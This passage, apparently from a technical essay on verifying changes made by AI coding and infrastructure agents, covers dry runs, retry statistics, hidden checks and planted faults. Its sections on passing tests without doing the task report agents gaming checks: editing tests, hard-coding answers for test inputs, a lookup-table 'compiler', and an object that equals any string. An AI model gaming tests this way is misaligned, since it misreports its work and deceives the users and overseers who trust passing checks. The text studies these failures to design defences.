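Rewinding the conversation but not the files was worse than not rewinding at all, presumably because the agent then had a false picture of its workspace. DAPLab's experiments with partly restored sessions suggested the same.

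MettleBench probably favours rewinding, because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%, while restarting with notes lowered it to 70.8%. A more direct test continued each of 50 failed attempts both with and without AgentRewind. The agent completed 30% of the tasks with it and 8% without it.

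These results are better than those of Graviet and Shah, possibly because AgentRewind lets the agent choose the checkpoint and keeps its conversation up to that point.

AgentRewind restores only the files in the workspace. It cannot undo network requests or changes in outside services, but it avoids repeating them by restoring earlier results from a log. In a shared workspace, it could also erase a colleague's edits, as the snapshots did in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments. It is therefore best suited to work on a disposable copy before the commit. After the commit, the software should reverse only the agent's own changes and check that nobody else has built on them.

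## Bad changes that pass every check

A dry run can predict a change's effects exactly and still approve a bad change, because it checks only the constraints somebody wrote down. Suppose the user in the running example asks the agent to cut the cost of the service, and the agent sets r to 0. R1 holds because m is still 4, R2 holds because 0 × 4 is 0, and R3 and R4 also hold, so the dry run passes and the commit switches the service off.

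A rule requiring r to be at least 1 would prevent this, but the agent could then set r to 1, and the service would go down whenever its only replica failed. The owner may have wanted two replicas but never written that rule because nobody had proposed fewer.

### Valid changes that miss the user's intent

In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) measured how often infrastructure code passes validation but doesn't do what the user wanted. GPT-4o, by now an old model, wrote Terraform files for 458 requests. Each file went through Terraform's technical validation, using a local imitation of AWS, and then through a policy that described what the user wanted. Of the 170 files that passed validation, 46 (27%) failed the policy, so a dry run without the policy would have accepted all 46.

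| What was wrong with the valid file | Cases |
|---|---|
| It used a resource that did not match the request | 14 |
| It left out a necessary resource | 12 |
| It used an outdated resource | 10 |
| It used the right resources with the wrong settings | 6 |

The cases add up to 42, so the classification seems to omit four files. The ten outdated resources may be less serious, since some probably still did what the user asked.

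Giving the model structured knowledge about Terraform's settings raised the share of files that passed validation from 37.1% to 75.3%, and the share that also matched the user's intent from 27.1% to 62.6%. If the two higher figures come from the same version of the system, the number of valid files that missed the intent rose from 46 to about 58. Such knowledge helps a model write files that Terraform accepts, but it helps less with matching what the user wants.

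Writing down the intent is also difficult. Nekrasov and colleagues had to correct 117 of the benchmark's 458 policies, which contained errors or were so strict that they rejected legitimate solutions.

Human reviewers also find problems in ordinary software changes that pass the tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. METR does not treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do, because the agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would.

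The gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests tends to be larger in larger programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature alone, but hidden tests combined the same features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. One agent-written database passed all of them but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for joining tables did not work with its code for grouping rows. Among the worst tenth of results, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

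A program that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones may simply contain a mistake, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out. Zhao and colleagues therefore use too broad a label when they call this whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent raises its score without doing the task.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Some cases are clearly deliberate exploits, though these were rare in the SpecBench experiment. In one run, the agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the lookup program because it scored higher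 on the visible tests.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this behaviour without guessing at the agent's reasons. It alters the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification, and tells agents to follow the specification, so any agent that passes has cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the software repair tasks in which one expected value was wrong. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text, so it could match two different answers at once.

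Newer models still do this, but at widely different rates. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used 20 small tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the specification. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of runs, a Qwen model in 69% and a DeepSeek model in 65%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. A good record on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, found that Sonnet 5.5 cheated on about a fifth of a set of impossible tasks taken from ImpossibleBench.

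Ambiguous instructions probably explain some of the cheating. Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification, but also that a task counted as accepted only when all the tests passed. When they added a sentence saying that the specification took priority, no agent cheated in 280 further runs across seven models. That sentence is easy to add to an agent's instructions, but it helps only if the specification states what the user wants. An agent told only to "cut the cost" has no specification that rules out r = 0.

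### Why retries let more bad changes through

Even an agent that never tries to cheat will eventually get a bad change accepted if it keeps trying. Suppose 1% of its proposals are right, right proposals always pass, and 5% of wrong ones pass. Each attempt has three possible outcomes:

- The proposal is right and passes, with probability 0.01.
- It is wrong and passes, with probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495.
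- It fails, with probability 1 − 0.01 − 0.0495 = 0.9405.

A single attempt therefore accepts a wrong change about 5% of the time. If the agent retries until something passes, it makes attempt number k only if the previous k − 1 all failed, which has probability 0.9405^(k−1). Adding up the chances over 20 attempts gives the probability of accepting a wrong change:

0.0495 × (1 + 0.9405 + … + 0.9405¹⁹) = 0.0495 × (1 − 0.9405²⁰) / 0.0595 ≈ 0.59

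| Attempts allowed | Accepts a right change | Accepts a wrong change | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 22.0% | 73.6% |
| 20 | 11.9% | 58.8% | 29.3% |
| no limit | 16.8% | 83.2% | 0% |

In every row, about 83% of the accepted changes are wrong. The probabilities of accepting a right change and a wrong one stay the same from one attempt to the next, so the share of wrong ones is always 0.0495/0.0595. Retrying makes an acceptance more likely, but it doesn't make the accepted change more likely to be right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general formula. If an attempt is right and accepted with probability *a*, and accepted at all with probability *s*, then N attempts produce a right acceptance with probability (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ). This never exceeds *a*/*s*, however large N is.

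Stricter checks or a more accurate agent would raise that limit. With the same agent, the checks could pass at most about one in 1,900 wrong proposals to get the wrong share below 5%. With the same checks, an agent that is right half the time would also bring the share below 5%.

It is optimistic to assume that right proposals always pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests can be too strict when developers wrote them to validate one particular change. If half of the right proposals failed, 91% of the accepted changes would be wrong. If the task is impossible, every accepted change is wrong, and 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one accepted change.

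In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan did an early study of this problem with language models. They generated 200 solutions to each of a set of short programming tasks, accepted the first that passed a limited set of tests, and judged it with a much larger set. If a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if the attempts were free.

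In their experiment, the wrong share rose with the number of attempts. The calculation above has a constant share because it covers only one task. Across many tasks, an agent solves the easy ones in its first few attempts, and most later attempts go to the hard ones, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are like the one above, and on the other half it is right in 50% of attempts:

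| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a right change accepted | Tasks with a wrong change accepted | Share of accepted changes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 3.7% | 13% |
| 5 | 48.7% | 13.3% | 21% |
| 20 | 53.6% | 31.8% | 37% |

Going from 5 to 20 attempts adds right changes on about 5% of tasks and wrong changes on about 18%.

Adding a second check helps less than one might expect because checks often pass the same wrong proposals. If two checks each pass 5% of wrong proposals and their errors are unrelated, only 0.25% of wrong proposals pass both. But when Iyengar examined eight language models that judged answers to mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of them.

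### Whether detailed feedback helps or hurts

The retry calculation assumes that the agent learns nothing from its failures. Feedback can change both *p*, the share of proposals that are right, and *f*, the share of wrong proposals that pass. Among accepted changes, the ratio of wrong to right is (1 − *p*) × *f* / *p*.

Detailed feedback may help by raising *p*, since an agent that learns about R2 stops proposing three replicas and looks for a change that works, as agents did in several of the experiments on failure messages. But it may also raise *f*, because the agent learns what the checks examine and can satisfy them without solving the problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that noticed that a date library's visible tests set the default conversion factors, and built that condition into its code.

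If feedback raises *p* from 1% to 10%, the share of accepted changes that are wrong falls as long as *f* stays below 55%. For example, if *f* rises to 20%, that share falls from 83% to 64%. If *f* rises to 55%, it stays at 83%.

Two experiments show that changes that pass only after feedback are less reliable than those that pass the first time. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) let models revise software repairs up to 15 times, using tests that a model had written. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) allowed two revisions of short programs that had to work and resist attacks. Both teams then ran hidden tests.

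| Experiment | Wrong among changes that passed at once | Wrong among changes that passed after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (22%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Liang and colleagues, structured feedback | 12 of 213 (6%) | 38 of 147 (26%) |

This doesn't prove that the feedback caused the errors. The changes that needed revision were probably for harder tasks, and the retry calculation predicts a similar pattern without any feedback. In the second experiment, feedback turned 80 programs that failed the hidden tests into ones that passed, and it broke none that had already passed.

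Withholding detail from the feedback did not clearly help either. When Ahmed and colleagues told the models only whether the test had passed, 8 of Claude's 14 accepted revisions were wrong, as were 11 of GPT-4o's 16. These samples are too small to tell whether the error rates differ from those with full feedback, and fewer revisions succeeded.

The quality of the check seems to matter more than the amount of detail. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) tested repairs to 98 statistical programs that ran correctly but used the wrong model for their data. Feedback from unit tests, which could not detect the fault, led to a repair in 36% of cases, compared with 46% with no feedback. Feedback that measured how badly the program fitted the data led to a repair in 84%.

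### Checks the agent cannot query

Keeping some checks hidden until just before the commit, and using them only once, prevents the agent from fitting its work to them. If the hidden checks catch four out of five of the wrong changes that pass the visible checks, the share of passing changes that are wrong in the retry example falls from 83% to 50%.

Asking the agent to ignore visible tests is not enough. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) found that models benefited from tests in the prompt almost as much when the prompt restricted their use. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding every test reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer legitimate tasks. Letting the agents read but not change the tests restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, although they could still write code for specific test inputs.

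One compromise is to show the agent only some of the checks. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes hiding 30% to 60% of the tests, including reworded cases and values exactly at a limit. When a hidden test fails in production, it becomes visible so that the agent can fix the problem, and each time someone has to write a new hidden test to replace it. If the agent could instead keep retrying until the hidden checks passed, they would become part of the dry run, even if the agent never saw their contents.

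Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. When Zhong and colleagues let them end a task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, though its success rate on ordinary tasks also fell slightly. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate fell much less.

### Planting faults to find the gaps

The 5% in the retry example is an assumption. An organisation can estimate its own figure by submitting changes it knows are bad, as the removal study in *Nidus* did for missing elements. In the running example, a test change to r = 0 would pass, revealing the missing rule without harming the service.

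A useful planted fault has to leave everything else working, or an unrelated check may catch it. Liang and colleagues accepted a set of security tests only if a secure program passed all of them and a vulnerable program that otherwise worked failed at least one. The results also had to be the same in three runs. Real mistakes are a good source of faults, because people don't have to invent them. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) rates a set of tests by the share of known faulty submissions it catches.

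A precise estimate of the share of bad changes that pass every check requires many planted faults. If 2 of 40 planted changes pass, the estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%. The estimate also covers only the kinds of fault that people planted, and agents may make others.

After a planted fault exposes a gap, someone has to write a check for it, but adding checks does not always help. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined several features, the gap between results on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 to 9 percentage points for the database task but grew by 25 points for the C compiler. The new tests helped where the agent could do the work but had not known it mattered.

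### Limits, logs and review

Limiting the number of dry runs prevents some wrong changes, but also some right ones. In the example with easy and hard tasks, lowering the limit from 20 attempts to 5 reduces the share of tasks with a wrong change from 31.8% to 13.3%, and the share with a right change from 53.6% to 48.7%. The lower limit is worthwhile unless a wrong change does very little harm. If all tasks are equally hard, the limit reduces right and wrong changes by the same proportion.

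Another option is to let the agent continue but have a person review any change that passes after the fifth attempt. In the same example, 79% of these late changes are wrong. A reviewer who judged all of them correctly would keep the right ones and stop the wrong ones, but would have to review about 23% of tasks.

This kind of review misses changes that are wrong from the start. Ghosh found that agents that cheated had not gone through longer runs of failed tests than agents that didn't. Reviewers should therefore also look at a random sample of the changes that passed on the first try.

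Both measures need a log that the agent can't edit. The log should count attempts per task rather than per session, or the agent could reset the count by starting a new session. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) recommends reporting how detailed the feedback was, which tests the agent could see and how many rounds it had. With these details, a reviewer can tell a change that passed unseen tests on the first attempt from one that an agent adjusted 15 times to fit tests it had read. Logs take up storage and can contain the same personal data and passwords as the copy.

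### Comparing the prediction with the result

Some gaps appear only after the commit. Before the dry run, the agent can state what the change should achieve, such as "the monthly bill falls by a fifth and response times stay the same". After the commit, the software compares this prediction and the dry-run results with what happened.

If the real service uses more memory than the copy did, the copy was inaccurate and needs to be improved. If the memory matches but customers start to complain, a constraint is missing and a new rule is needed. Comparing the dry run with the real outcome can reveal a need that nobody has thought of, which planting faults can't do.

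This method detects a bad change only after it has caused harm. It works best for changes that the software can undo or apply to one replica first. It also requires monitoring for long enough to notice problems that develop slowly, and other changes made in the meantime can hide the cause.

### Free or metered dry runs

Nidus does not penalise agents for failed dry runs. A failed dry run does little harm, and it can teach the agent a rule that it would otherwise learn from a rejected commit. If failures counted against it, the agent might test less and commit more, or avoid ambitious changes that need several attempts.

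The case for metering attempts is that each extra one gives a wrong change another chance to pass the checks. In ImpossibleBench, letting agents submit several times with feedback raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. The increase in cheating matters less than it seems to because most real tasks are possible, but a wrong change that passes can do far more harm than a failed task.

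The two positions are compatible if the number of failed dry runs affects only how much scrutiny the final change gets. The agent can then explore as much as its time and token budget allows. A change to a private test server could go ahead after 20 attempts. A change to customers' records could require a person's approval after five failures, and the hidden checks should run only once.
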